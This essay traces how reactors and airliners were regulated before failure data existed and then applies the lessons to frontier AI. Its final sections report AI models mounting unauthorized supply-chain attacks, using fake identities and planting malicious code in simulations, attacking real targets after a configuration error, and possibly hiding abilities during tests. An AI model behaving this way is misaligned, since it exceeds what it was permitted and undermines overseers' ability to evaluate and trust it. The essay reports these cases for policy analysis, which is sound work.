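The curve did away with the sharp boundary between credible and incredible accidents, which American regulators had never defined. But a plant could have many possible accidents just below the curve, and their risks would add up. The frequencies of the largest releases were also still guesses.

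Around 1970 the AEC's staff was arguing with manufacturers about reactors that might fail to shut down after a routine upset. During that dispute, the staff wrote down an informal goal that a major accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and any one kind of accident less than once in ten million. No regulator could confirm either figure from experience.

### The Reactor Safety Study

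In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chance of a serious reactor accident. The agency's leaders hoped his work would reassure the public and "bury" WASH-740, the 1957 study of accident damage. Commissioner James Ramey, worried about the publicity, said of the new study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." The project eventually employed nearly 60 experts, cost several million dollars, and produced the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400.

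Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. Bell Labs had developed the method in 1962 for the American missile programme, and Wellock reproduces its example of a household water heater. The tank bursts if the relief valve sticks (A) and the gas stays on because the thermostat (B), the controller (C) or the gas valve (D) has failed. In symbols:

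$$F = A\,(B + C + D)$$

For rare failures, "and" means multiplying the probabilities and "or" means adding them. An event tree works forwards, from a first mishap through each system that might contain it. Here is a very simple one for a reactor, with invented numbers. A cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, emergency cooling fails once in 100 times, and the containment fails in one core melt out of ten:

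| After the pipe breaks | Result | Times per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | Core survives | 990 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | Core melts, small release | 9 |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | Core melts, large release | 1 |

The one in 100 for emergency cooling comes from a fault tree. Suppose that there are two pumps, each of which fails 3 percent of the time, and that both depend on a power supply that fails 0.9 percent of the time. Cooling is lost if both pumps fail or the power does:

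$$0.03^2 + 0.009 = 0.0099$$

Power supply failures account for about nine-tenths of core melts, so halving those failures would reduce core melts by 45 percent. Pumps that never failed would reduce them by only 9 percent.

In May 1973, before he had done much of this analysis, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious effects on health. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of any core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because most core melts would not harm many people, but the AEC had expected a figure much closer to one in a million. The final report of October 1975 gave one in 20,000, with an upper bound of about one in 3,000. With 100 reactors, the main estimate meant one core melt every 200 years on average.

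Small pipe breaks, human errors and common-cause failures contributed most of the risk. The huge pipe break that had occupied the AEC's hearings for two years contributed much less. The sponsors had wanted the study for public relations, but it produced an unwelcome number and an unexpected list of weaknesses. This is some evidence that the method's results did not just reflect what its users already believed.

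### The 1978 review

Critics attacked the report as soon as it appeared. Its executive summary compared the risks of reactor accidents with those of plane crashes and other familiar dangers, as if all were known equally well. The NRC, which had inherited the study from the AEC, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis (not the Lewis who reported on the NRX accident).

The group reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. It blamed poor data, weak statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common causes. For some of these, Rasmussen's team had calculated the chance of two parts both failing if they were independent and the chance if they always failed together, then taken the geometric mean. If two pumps each fail once in 100 times, both would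 fail once in 10,000 times on the first assumption and once in 100 on the second, so the team's method would give one in 1,000. That may be a reasonable guess, but it is not based on evidence of how often the pumps fail together.

Lewis's group still thought fault and event trees were sound and that the NRC should use them more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

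### Independence and completeness

Stephen Hanauer, who had recruited Rasmussen, had raised the main objections himself some years earlier. He doubted that analysts could be sure they had considered every way a plant might fail, that their models matched real accidents, or that they had enough failure data.

A hidden connection between core melts and containment failures, such as the China syndrome, can make large releases much more frequent. If the pumps' power supply in the small reactor example also ran equipment that the containment needed, large releases would happen nine times per million reactor-years instead of once. The FAA also warns applicants that systems they assume are independent may not be. It asks them to consider fires, burst tyres, maintenance errors and anything else that could disable neighbouring systems together.

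Omissions are harder to deal with, because engineers cannot find them by checking what is on the diagram. The sociologist John Downer points out in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, published in The MIT Press Reader, that when failures are supposed to be a billion hours apart, even extraordinarily rare influences become important. The same is true of unlikely mistakes in the analysis. Suppose a calculation gives one failure in a billion hours, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineers have missed something and the true rate is one in 100,000 hours. The expected rate is then about eleven failures in a billion hours, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

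Defenders of the method reply that it can rank a plant's weaknesses even when the total is unreliable. In the example, if every failure probability in the cooling system were three times too low, the power supply would still cause about three-quarters of the cooling failures and be the first thing to fix. If they were all ten times too low, pumps and power would matter equally. The ranking can therefore stay the same despite moderate errors, but larger ones can change it, and it cannot include a weakness that nobody has thought of. This supports using the numbers to decide what to improve, but gives little support for using them to decide that a plant is safe enough.

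### Software

Engineers can calculate a system's failure rate when nobody can measure it directly, but only if they can test its parts. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in the early 1990s that this method does not work for software. A program fails when a situation arises that its programmers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, so there are no failure rates for standard parts from which to calculate the rate for the whole program.

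The remaining option is to test the complete program for three billion hours, the total flying time of the 1,000-aircraft fleet over a thousand years. Ten thousand computers running at once would still need 34 years, and the tests would have to resemble real flights closely enough to include the situations that matter.

Butler and Finelli also considered running several programs written by separate teams and letting them vote, as the Trident's autopilots did. If the programs failed independently, each would need to be only modestly reliable, which testing could show. But people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that a particular set of programs almost never fails together, engineers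 would have to test for a very rare event, which is the kind of testing they were trying to avoid.

They argue that tests cannot establish reliability at this level, not that software is unreliable. Aviation regulators have largely accepted this. Instead of asking for a software failure rate, they require stricter development and checking when a mistake could do more harm. The one-in-a-billion calculation for an airliner's flight controls therefore covers the computer hardware but not software errors.

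## What later accidents showed about the early rules

Most of the early reactor rules were in force by the end of 1974. Within five years, two accidents at American power stations had tested them, and both began with something the regulators had treated as minor.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were sealing a hole in a wall where cables ran from a room below the control room into the Unit 1 reactor building. According to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant*, they had broken the old seal to add cables and were using a candle to check a temporary seal for air leaks. The flame set the temporary seal alight, and the draught carried the fire through the wall and along the cables.

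The Browns Ferry fire burned for about seven and a half hours and disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling and much of Unit 2's, according to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013). The plant had backup pumps, as the single-failure criterion required, but many of their cables ran close to those of the equipment they backed up. Operators kept the Unit 1 core covered with pumps that were not part of the safety systems, and no fuel melted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* estimates that the water fell from about 15 feet above the core to about 18 inches, though other accounts put the lowest level at about four feet.

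Regulators had considered fire before the 1975 accident at Browns Ferry. The NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) quotes a 1971 design criterion that required companies to minimise the chance and effects of fires but did not say how far apart cables had to be. Guidance on keeping electrical systems physically separate followed in February 1974, after Unit 1 had started up. After the fire, according to Nuclear Engineering International, every American plant had to keep duplicate safety cables at least 20 feet apart or protect them with barriers and firefighting equipment. The fire did about $10 million of direct damage, and the 18-month shutdown cost another $300 to $500 million.

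### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but it made the valve appear closed.

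The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel. Operators judged it from the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls the system's pressure. The pressuriser looked full while the core was losing water. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut it back because they thought there was too much water. The leak went on for more than two hours. By the 1955 decay-heat formula, a reactor of this size (about 2,770 megawatts of heat) would still have been producing about 33 megawatts then. About half of the core was later found to have melted.

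President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In its October 1979 report, *The Need for Change*, the commission accepted that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The equipment that companies had installed to deal with a huge pipe break could therefore have coped with this small leak. But a huge break happens too fast for operators to do much about it, and this leak lasted two hours, during which their actions made the accident worse.

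At Three Mile Island, the containment stayed intact and held almost all of the radioactive material. The NRC puts the average dose to the two million people living nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The highest dose at the site boundary was below 100 millirem, less than 1/250 of the 25 rem that the 1962 siting rule allowed. The Kemeny Commission cited one projection of 0.7 extra cancers in a population where about 325,000 people would die of cancer anyway. The commission thought the most serious health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress.

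The containment also survived a hydrogen burn that its designers had not planned for. Overheated fuel cladding had reacted with steam to make the hydrogen. When it burned that afternoon, the pressure inside the building briefly reached about 28 pounds per square inch, roughly half of what the building was designed to hold. Engineers had chosen that strength to contain steam from a broken pipe, but the margin covered the burn as well. On the Comet, a margin against one kind of failure had given false confidence about another.

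The Three Mile Island accident did not settle the argument about the China syndrome, because the molten fuel never got through the reactor vessel. The presidential commission that investigated the accident calculated that even if the fuel had melted through, the building and the rock beneath it would probably have contained most of the radioactivity, but said it could not be certain.

### What the Kemeny Commission blamed

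The commission concluded that "the fundamental problems are people-related problems and not equipment problems", and it counted the regulator among those people. It found that the NRC and the industry had studied large pipe breaks thoroughly and assumed that smaller accidents needed less attention. Licence applicants had to analyse only single failures, so training did not prepare operators for two independent ones. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

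Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, gave a clear warning about a similar accident in which operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it had not done so before Three Mile Island. By 1979 the NRC had also received warnings and collected large amounts of useful data from running plants, but it was failing to learn from them because it had no systematic way to look for patterns.

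Two of the commission's other criticisms concerned methods from the early years:

- *Licensing with questions open.* Three Mile Island had held its operating licence for 13 months with several safety issues unresolved. The NRC could call a problem "generic" if it affected many plants, license each plant without solving it, and put off the decision.
- *The low population zone.* The siting calculation gave this plant a zone of two miles, yet during the accident the NRC considered evacuating people as far as 20 miles away. The commission wanted the concept abandoned.

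The Kemeny Commission's report on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident warned that companies had begun to equate safety with compliance with a huge body of rules. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but the NRC still has commissioners. The NRC did require better training, control-room instruments and emergency plans, and it stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police itself.

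### Core melts since the Rasmussen study

Wellock credits the Rasmussen study, which had ranked small leaks above the largest pipe break, with identifying weaknesses that led to the accident. Its estimate of how often cores would melt, one in 20,000 reactor-years, is harder to judge. The table applies it to approximate totals for commercial power reactors, leaving out smaller fuel melts such as the one at Fermi:

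| Record | Reactor-years | Core melts expected | Core melts that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, up to Three Mile Island | 500 | 0.025 | 1 |
| United States, since then | 4,500 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Whole world, to date | 20,000 | 1 | 5 reactors in 3 accidents |

If the study's main estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown in the first 500 American reactor-years was 2.5 percent. At the study's upper bound of one in 3,000 per reactor-year, the chance was about 15 percent. The accident counts against the main estimate but does not refute it, partly because counting reactor-years only up to an accident makes accidents look more common than they are. The forum post *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* also notes that the study had not analysed the type of reactor that had the accident.

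For the whole world, the result depends on whether one counts accidents or melted cores. Chernobyl melted one core in 1986, and the tsunami at Fukushima led to three meltdowns in 2011. With one accident expected, three or more would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time. Five or more independent meltdowns would happen less than half a percent of the time, but the three at Fukushima were not independent because they had a common cause. Chernobyl's reactor was also very different in design from those at the American plants Rasmussen studied.

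One way to learn more from so few accidents is to study precursors, events that went part of the way towards a core melt. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues did this in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, mainly for second-generation Western reactors. They found a major improvement since Three Mile Island, and a recent rate close to what plants' own risk assessments calculate. Studying precursors is more informative than counting core melts, but it requires a model to estimate how close each event came, and that model can miss things too. The NRC later found failures that analysts had understood less well in 1975, including leaking seals on the main coolant pumps.

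### The first jets and the aircraft they replaced

Aviation has had enough accidents to give meaningful rates. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2019) counts aircraft destroyed or written off per million departures, from 1959 to 2018:

| Aircraft | Losses with deaths | All losses |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707 and 720 | 4.28 | 8.84 |
| Douglas DC-8 | 4.00 | 5.89 |
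| Boeing 727 | 0.73 | 1.24 |
| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) groups jets into four generations and gives ten-year averages for fatal accidents per million flights. The first generation averaged 2.45 around 1981, and the second averaged 1.11 around 2008. In the decade to 2025, the third generation averaged 0.14 and the fourth, which has computer-controlled flight, averaged 0.04. Airbus makes most of the fourth-generation aircraft in service, so it has an interest in this comparison. Different airlines also fly the older and newer types, often from different airports.

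It is less clear whether the first jets were safer than piston airliners. Around 1960, when most airliners still had propellers, British officials estimated that there was about one fatal accident in every million landings. In Boeing's recent figures, about half of fatal accidents happen during final approach and landing. If that share was similar in 1960, the older aircraft had roughly two fatal accidents per million flights, about half the rate of the 707 and DC-8.

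This crude estimate may understate the jets' safety because their figures include decades of later service, some of it as ageing freighters. But it doesn't support the idea that the first jets were safer per flight. They did better per kilometre. Worldwide, passenger deaths on scheduled airlines fell from about 0.8 per 100 million passenger-kilometres in 1960 to about 0.2 in 1970, as jets took over. Longer flights explain part of the fall, since doubling the distance of each flight halves the death rate per kilometre even if each flight is just as dangerous.

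The 727 is better evidence of learning. Boeing built it about five years after the 707, and its fatal loss rate was about a sixth as high. Part of the difference may be due to where and how airlines flew it, but experience with the first jets probably helped too.

### The Electra

The Lockheed Electra, a four-engine turboprop airliner, entered service in January 1959. That September, one broke up over Texas eleven days after delivery, killing 34 people. In March 1960, another lost a wing over Indiana, killing 63.

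Investigators traced both accidents to whirl flutter. A spinning propeller behaves like a gyroscope, so a push to one side also tilts it up or down, and its hub can start to move in a circle. A stiff engine mount damps this motion. If the mount is damaged, the circle can grow, which weakens the mount further and slows the motion from about five cycles a second to three. That was close to the wing's natural frequency, so the wing flapped until it broke.

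Engineers had described whirl flutter in theory in 1938, but it had not caused trouble in service, and Lockheed had shown that the Electra was free of flutter with its engine mounts intact. The fail-safe rule had made designers consider what would happen if part of a wing broke, but nobody had properly considered the same for an engine mount. The rules now require makers to show that an aircraft stays free of flutter after an engine mount fails.

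The Federal Aviation Agency cut the Electra's speed limit instead of grounding it, and let airlines keep carrying passengers while Lockheed strengthened the mounts and wings. This was risky, especially before investigators had confirmed the cause, but no more Electras broke up this way during the restriction.

### What people had foreseen

For most of these accidents, somebody had described at least part of the danger beforehand:

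| Accident | Foreseen | Learned from the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | Metal fatigue | Overloading a test cabin could hide its short life |
| Electra, 1959 and 1960 | Whirl flutter, in theory | A damaged mount could start it in service |
| SL-1, 1961 | A violent runaway | A worker might pull the rod that far by hand |
| Fermi, 1966 | An unstable core, which did not occur | A loose metal sheet could block the coolant |
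| Browns Ferry, 1975 | Fires and common causes | One fire could disable all of a reactor's emergency cooling |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Small leaks and operator errors | Operators could miss a melting core for hours |

The table makes early experts look more perceptive than they were, because it is easy to find the right warning once an accident has happened. Experts also worried about many things that have not happened. No commercial water-cooled reactor has had a burst pressure vessel or a complete break of its largest cooling pipe, the two accidents that took up much of the regulators' time. Inspection and better manufacturing may have prevented these accidents, or they may always have been very unlikely.

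Still, the table suggests that regulators failed to act on known hazards more often than they failed to foresee hazards. At Browns Ferry, they had the right aim but had set no measurable requirement. At Three Mile Island, the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

### Margins, small numbers or luck

A good early record can mean that the margins worked, that there was too little operation for a rare accident to show up, or that the industry was lucky. Small numbers explain a lot of the quiet 1960s. Suppose that early power reactors would have melted a core once in 500 reactor-years, which is far worse than anyone would have accepted. The chance of getting through the first 100 reactor-years without a melt would still have been

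$$e^{-100/500} \approx 82\%$$

Accidents that test a barrier are better evidence of whether margins worked than years without accidents. The containment at Three Mile Island worked, but one success is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95 percent. At Fukushima, where the containments were smaller and of a different type, all three reactors with melted cores released large amounts of radioactivity. This supports the ACRS's worry in 1966 that a core melt could cause the containment to fail. The outcome at Browns Ferry was partly luck, because the operators depended on a few pumps that the fire happened not to disable.

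The choice of examples also affects the result. Reactors and airliners have long safety records because people kept using them. The usual comparisons leave out the US Army's small power reactors, which the Army gave up in the 1970s, and passenger airships, which airlines gave up after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. The aviation tables begin in 1958 or 1959, so they also leave out the first Comets. Someone who picked technologies in 1950, before knowing which would last, would probably find a worse average safety record.

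It can also be hard to tell which methods made the surviving technologies safer. Touzet and colleagues argue that risk modelling partly explains the large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, which is plausible for the later gains. But the early improvements must have come largely from other things, such as better equipment, better training and crash investigations. Boeing had the much safer 727 in service 18 years before the FAA adopted numerical targets for aircraft systems, and the NRC made little use of Rasmussen's methods until after Three Mile Island.

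## Does this history answer the objection that AI has no track record?

An engineer arguing that a new airliner or water-cooled reactor is safe can draw on decades of operating records from earlier ones. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have no comparable record. The objection is that a safety plan borrowed from the older industries would therefore lack the evidence that makes their plans work.

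Several specialists have made a similar point. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that frontier AI involves more uncertainty than industries that already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. It attributed this to a "lack of established theory and practice", and thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then.

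*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) makes a similar point about safeguards. Practitioners in older fields know the limits of their safeguards from long use. Many AI safeguards are recent, and some have no sustained record in real conditions, so a developer who lists them cannot say as confidently how well they will work.

The objection is hardest to answer when AI is compared with medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that drug regulators mostly know what to look for. Doctors have described liver damage from drugs for decades, and statisticians can model how often it happens. With AI, regulators may be unable to put probabilities on the harms or even to list them. Being unable to list the harms is a bigger problem than lacking failure rates, because a regulator can allow for an uncertain rate but not for a harm nobody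 has thought of.

None of these writers concludes that regulation is hopeless, so the strongest form of the objection goes further than they do. AISI wanted researchers to start sketching safety cases early, and Carpenter and Ezell say explicitly that they have not shown that approval rules for AI are impossible.

### The counterpoint

The history of reactors and jets suggests this reply:

1. Governments regulated power reactors and jet airliners before anyone had enough operating experience to estimate how often they would have serious accidents.
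2. The regulators' main methods, such as distance, margins, chosen accidents and approval in steps, did not need those estimates.
3. Some of these methods made people safer, although the regulators also missed important dangers.
4. So a lack of failure statistics does not, by itself, make safety regulation impossible or useless.

The first two premises are secure. The third is harder to prove, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1960s without the rules. But the containment at Three Mile Island held after half the core melted, and the conclusion is modest enough that a few successes like that can support it. It does not imply that the same methods would work for AI.

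Safety cases have a similar history. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, nine years after Calder Hall opened. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces their spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which persuaded people that fixed design rules did not make companies examine their systems thoroughly. Accidents therefore helped create demand for safety cases, but the first users did not have decades of data.

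Regulation may also need to come before the data. Carpenter and Ezell explain that companies test more when a regulator can refuse approval, so some of what we know about drug risks comes from testing that regulators demanded. Buhl and colleagues add that if nobody can make a convincing case for a very capable system, the developer should hold it back. The AEC's staff reasoned similarly about reactors in large cities, treating a lack of operating experience as a reason for more caution.

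### Early methods and present AI practice

Most of the early methods have a rough counterpart in AI:

| Early method | Closest AI practice | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and containment | Security to stop people stealing a model, or the model copying itself elsewhere | A stolen copy can run anywhere |
| Design margins | Adding safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability | Nobody has a reliable measure of the "load" |
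| A chosen accident | Ability thresholds for dangers such as help with biological weapons | The dangers have no common physical cause |
| Destructive tests | Official tests with safeguards off | A model may behave differently in a test |
| Licensing in steps | Testing before release, and limited release before wider release | Companies mostly decide when to take the next step |
| Provisional rules | Company safety frameworks, revised as models improve | Companies write and revise them |

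Anthropic applied a margin in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make biological and other weapons. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. It chose the pessimistic assumption where it could not measure, as the AEC did when it assumed that all the early emergency water would miss the core. Buhl and colleagues suggest a more explicit margin. Their sample safety case allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt a model and connect it to other software, and it expires when that allowance runs out.

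Limited release dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse between releases. This resembles gradually bringing a reactor to full power, but the operators at Fermi could shut the reactor down when the alarms went off. A developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once it has published them. A company that keeps the weights and offers the model as an online service can still withdraw it.

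The tests with safeguards off are the closest match. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it simulated cybersecurity tests to see whether it would attack targets without permission. AISI switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block forbidden hacking, to see what the model would attempt without them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, describes how it created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

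In a second test, the institute built a company network called Zero Energy, had its security design reviewed, and left no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. Nobody was defending it, and a setup error had given the model some extra access at the start.

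Twelve runs provide quite a lot of information about a common event, though almost none about a rare accident. If the model succeeded less than 78 percent of the time under these conditions, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be below 5 percent. Regulators can therefore measure some dangerous abilities without a long record, but they cannot use the same result to estimate how often someone will carry out such an attack on a real company. The destructive reactor tests had a similar limit. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

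Company safety frameworks are much less developed than these tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted partly from nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent.

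The lack of a track record explains only part of this. The gap between the best practices combined and the median company was widest in governance, where the best practices would have scored 75 percent and the median company scored 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. A company does not need accident statistics to appoint an auditor. The objection fits risk analysis better, since even the best practices combined scored only 39 percent there. The scores measure what companies put in writing, so actual practice may be better or worse.

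Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. The Civil Aeronautics Board loosened some of its early jet rules too, but it was a public authority and gave its reasons.

The law now gives these frameworks some force. California requires large developers to publish them and can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own. The European Union expects companies that sign its code of practice to submit theirs, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan found that governments in other high-risk industries commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, while AI relied mainly on companies to govern themselves. Setting such a limit requires a political decision more than a long track record, and the AEC had hardly any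 basis for the 300-rem thyroid limit it chose.

### The record AI already has

Only one of the three meanings of "no track record" fits AI well: a lack of experience with it at the size and in the use now proposed. Huge numbers of people have used chatbots for years, and things have gone wrong.

In 2026 several AI systems attacked real outside targets during cybersecurity tests, though their instructions were only to complete the test. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. It had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The error was in an ordinary part of the test setup, much as an ordinary sheet of metal blocked the coolant at Fermi.

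These incidents are useful evidence, but nobody can turn them into a failure rate without knowing how many comparable tests went well. Public databases of AI incidents have a similar problem. Ziosi and colleagues note that many rely on voluntary reports, so they probably over-represent events that attracted attention. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that the records often omit which tools or abilities the AI used. Damage estimates also differ so much between sources that researchers struggle to check their risk models against past events.

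Better reporting would help, but AI companies replace their leading models within months, and the 3/n rule applies only to a system that stays the same. Experience with the old model is still relevant, as experience with Dresden I was to the larger plants that followed it, but it is least useful for judging capabilities the old model lacked.

Numerical targets are as hard to verify for AI as they were for early reactors. In the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in 10 million or more per year. To show by experience alone that a model stayed below this limit, a developer would have to run it unchanged for about 30 million years without such an event.

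### Known physics

The early methods also relied on conditions that AI may not meet, most obviously an understanding of how the machine works. By 1955 reactor engineers could calculate how much heat a core would give off a day after shutdown. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no comparable theory. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody designs the internal logic that results.

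One reply is that the early engineers also lacked a good deal of physics. Dietrich could not tell what had made BORAX-I explode. De Havilland and its regulator misunderstood how a pressure test affects fatigue, and the AEC's commissioners did not know that hydrogen would make fuel cladding brittle. Regulators approved reactors and airliners anyway, and corrected some of their rules after experiments or accidents.

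This reply is only partly convincing, because the early engineers knew the most important quantity. They could calculate how much radioactivity a reactor contained from its power and running time, and no accident could release more than that. The Brookhaven group could estimate the deaths from a large release without knowing what would cause it. Nobody can calculate a similar upper limit on the harm an AI model could do.

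Developers can still limit what a model can reach. A model without internet access, passwords or control of equipment can do less harm directly. Such limits are probably the closest thing AI has to containment, and they do not require a theory of how the model thinks. But the 2026 incidents happened when this kind of barrier failed, and containing a model that can break into a well-designed network requires a stronger barrier.

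### A finite list of accidents

Regulators could test a reactor design against a few chosen accidents. Touzet and colleagues argue that this approach is unworkable for advanced AI, for three reasons:

- *Range.* People use general-purpose models in countless settings, and new models can have abilities that nobody expected. With so little understanding of how they work, it is extremely difficult to draw up a complete and stable list of accidents.
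- *Evasion.* A model can find ways around a rule, for example by meeting its wording while defeating its purpose. Even a well-defined limit may therefore not hold.
- *Testing.* Nobody can directly test for some of the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of an AI system, and it is unclear which measurements would give a warning.

Touzet and colleagues still want some fixed guarantees. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all of them combine probabilities with requirements that apply regardless of probability. For instance, banks mostly manage risk with probabilities, but regulators also make them show that they could survive a specified recession. Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both. They think some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove this. Since nobody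 can do so for current models, they call for urgent research into provably safe AI and into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

The early regulators' lists were also incomplete, which weakens the argument from range. They were still useful, since emergency cooling designed for a huge pipe break could also have handled the small leak at Three Mile Island. An incomplete list is poor proof of safety, but it can still set a minimum standard. AISI's Zero Energy network already works somewhat like this, as a fixed scenario with a clear result.

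AI is at a disadvantage here because it can cause harm in more varied ways. Serious reactor accidents mostly harmed the public by releasing radioactivity, so regulators could plan for a very large release and hope that the same protections would work for causes they had missed. A safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make a virus does little to stop a model from breaking into a power company, so planning for one well-chosen AI accident would protect against far fewer of the others.

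The demand for zero probability also goes beyond what the five industries achieve. A reactor that survives a specified pipe break can still melt in another way, and aviation accepts a small chance of catastrophic failure. A mathematical proof could be incomplete in the same way as a list of hazards, since it covers only the properties and circumstances that people thought to specify. Proofs could still be very valuable for narrow claims, such as that a model cannot send data out of a particular computer.

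### Parts that can be tested separately

Nobody could measure the failure rate of a whole automatic landing system, but the makers could test its parts and combine the results. Touzet and colleagues note that an AI model has no parts that engineers can evaluate independently. Engineers cannot, for example, remove whatever makes the model refuse dangerous requests and test it separately.

The same is largely true of ordinary software, which aviation regulators approve by checking how companies develop it instead of asking for a failure rate. That is a good precedent for regulating AI without failure rates, though people can write and review an airliner's software line by line, and they cannot do this with a model's billions of numbers.

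The system around a model does have separate parts, which may include a classifier that blocks some requests, limits on who can use the model, and staff who watch for misuse. AISI could switch off GPT-6 Astra's classifiers, so evaluators can also test what they add. Engineers can then study how the parts work together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, by Touzet and colleagues, gives an example in which an automatic filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the person who could have overruled it responds too late.

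This example uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe decisions and missing feedback as well as broken parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) responds to the complaint that the method is subjective. It argues that expert judgment may be the most appropriate basis when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe, since numerical methods can break down for unprecedented events. The ACRS worked in a similar way, and STPA shares its weakness, because experts can agree and still be wrong.

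### A hazard that adapts

Steam and metal fatigue do not change their behaviour when a regulator writes a new rule. People who want to misuse AI do. If a safeguard stops 99.9 percent of attempts, and someone makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Real attackers will probably do better than this, because they learn from each failure. A safeguard's high success rate in a laboratory test may therefore not predict how well it will work against a determined attacker.

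AI models may also adapt to tests. Stelling and colleagues list the possibility that an advanced system could hide dangerous abilities during tests, and Carpenter and Ezell mention a concern that training could teach models to behave well only when they are being tested. People have cheated in older industries too. A metallurgist falsified tests on steel for US Navy submarines, for example, but the steel itself could not recognise a test. If a model can, more testing of the same kind may only make people more confident in a misleading result.

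Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack targets it would leave alone if it knew they were real. This could have affected AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra. Even if it did, that would not be very reassuring, because the models in the Anthropic incidents discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

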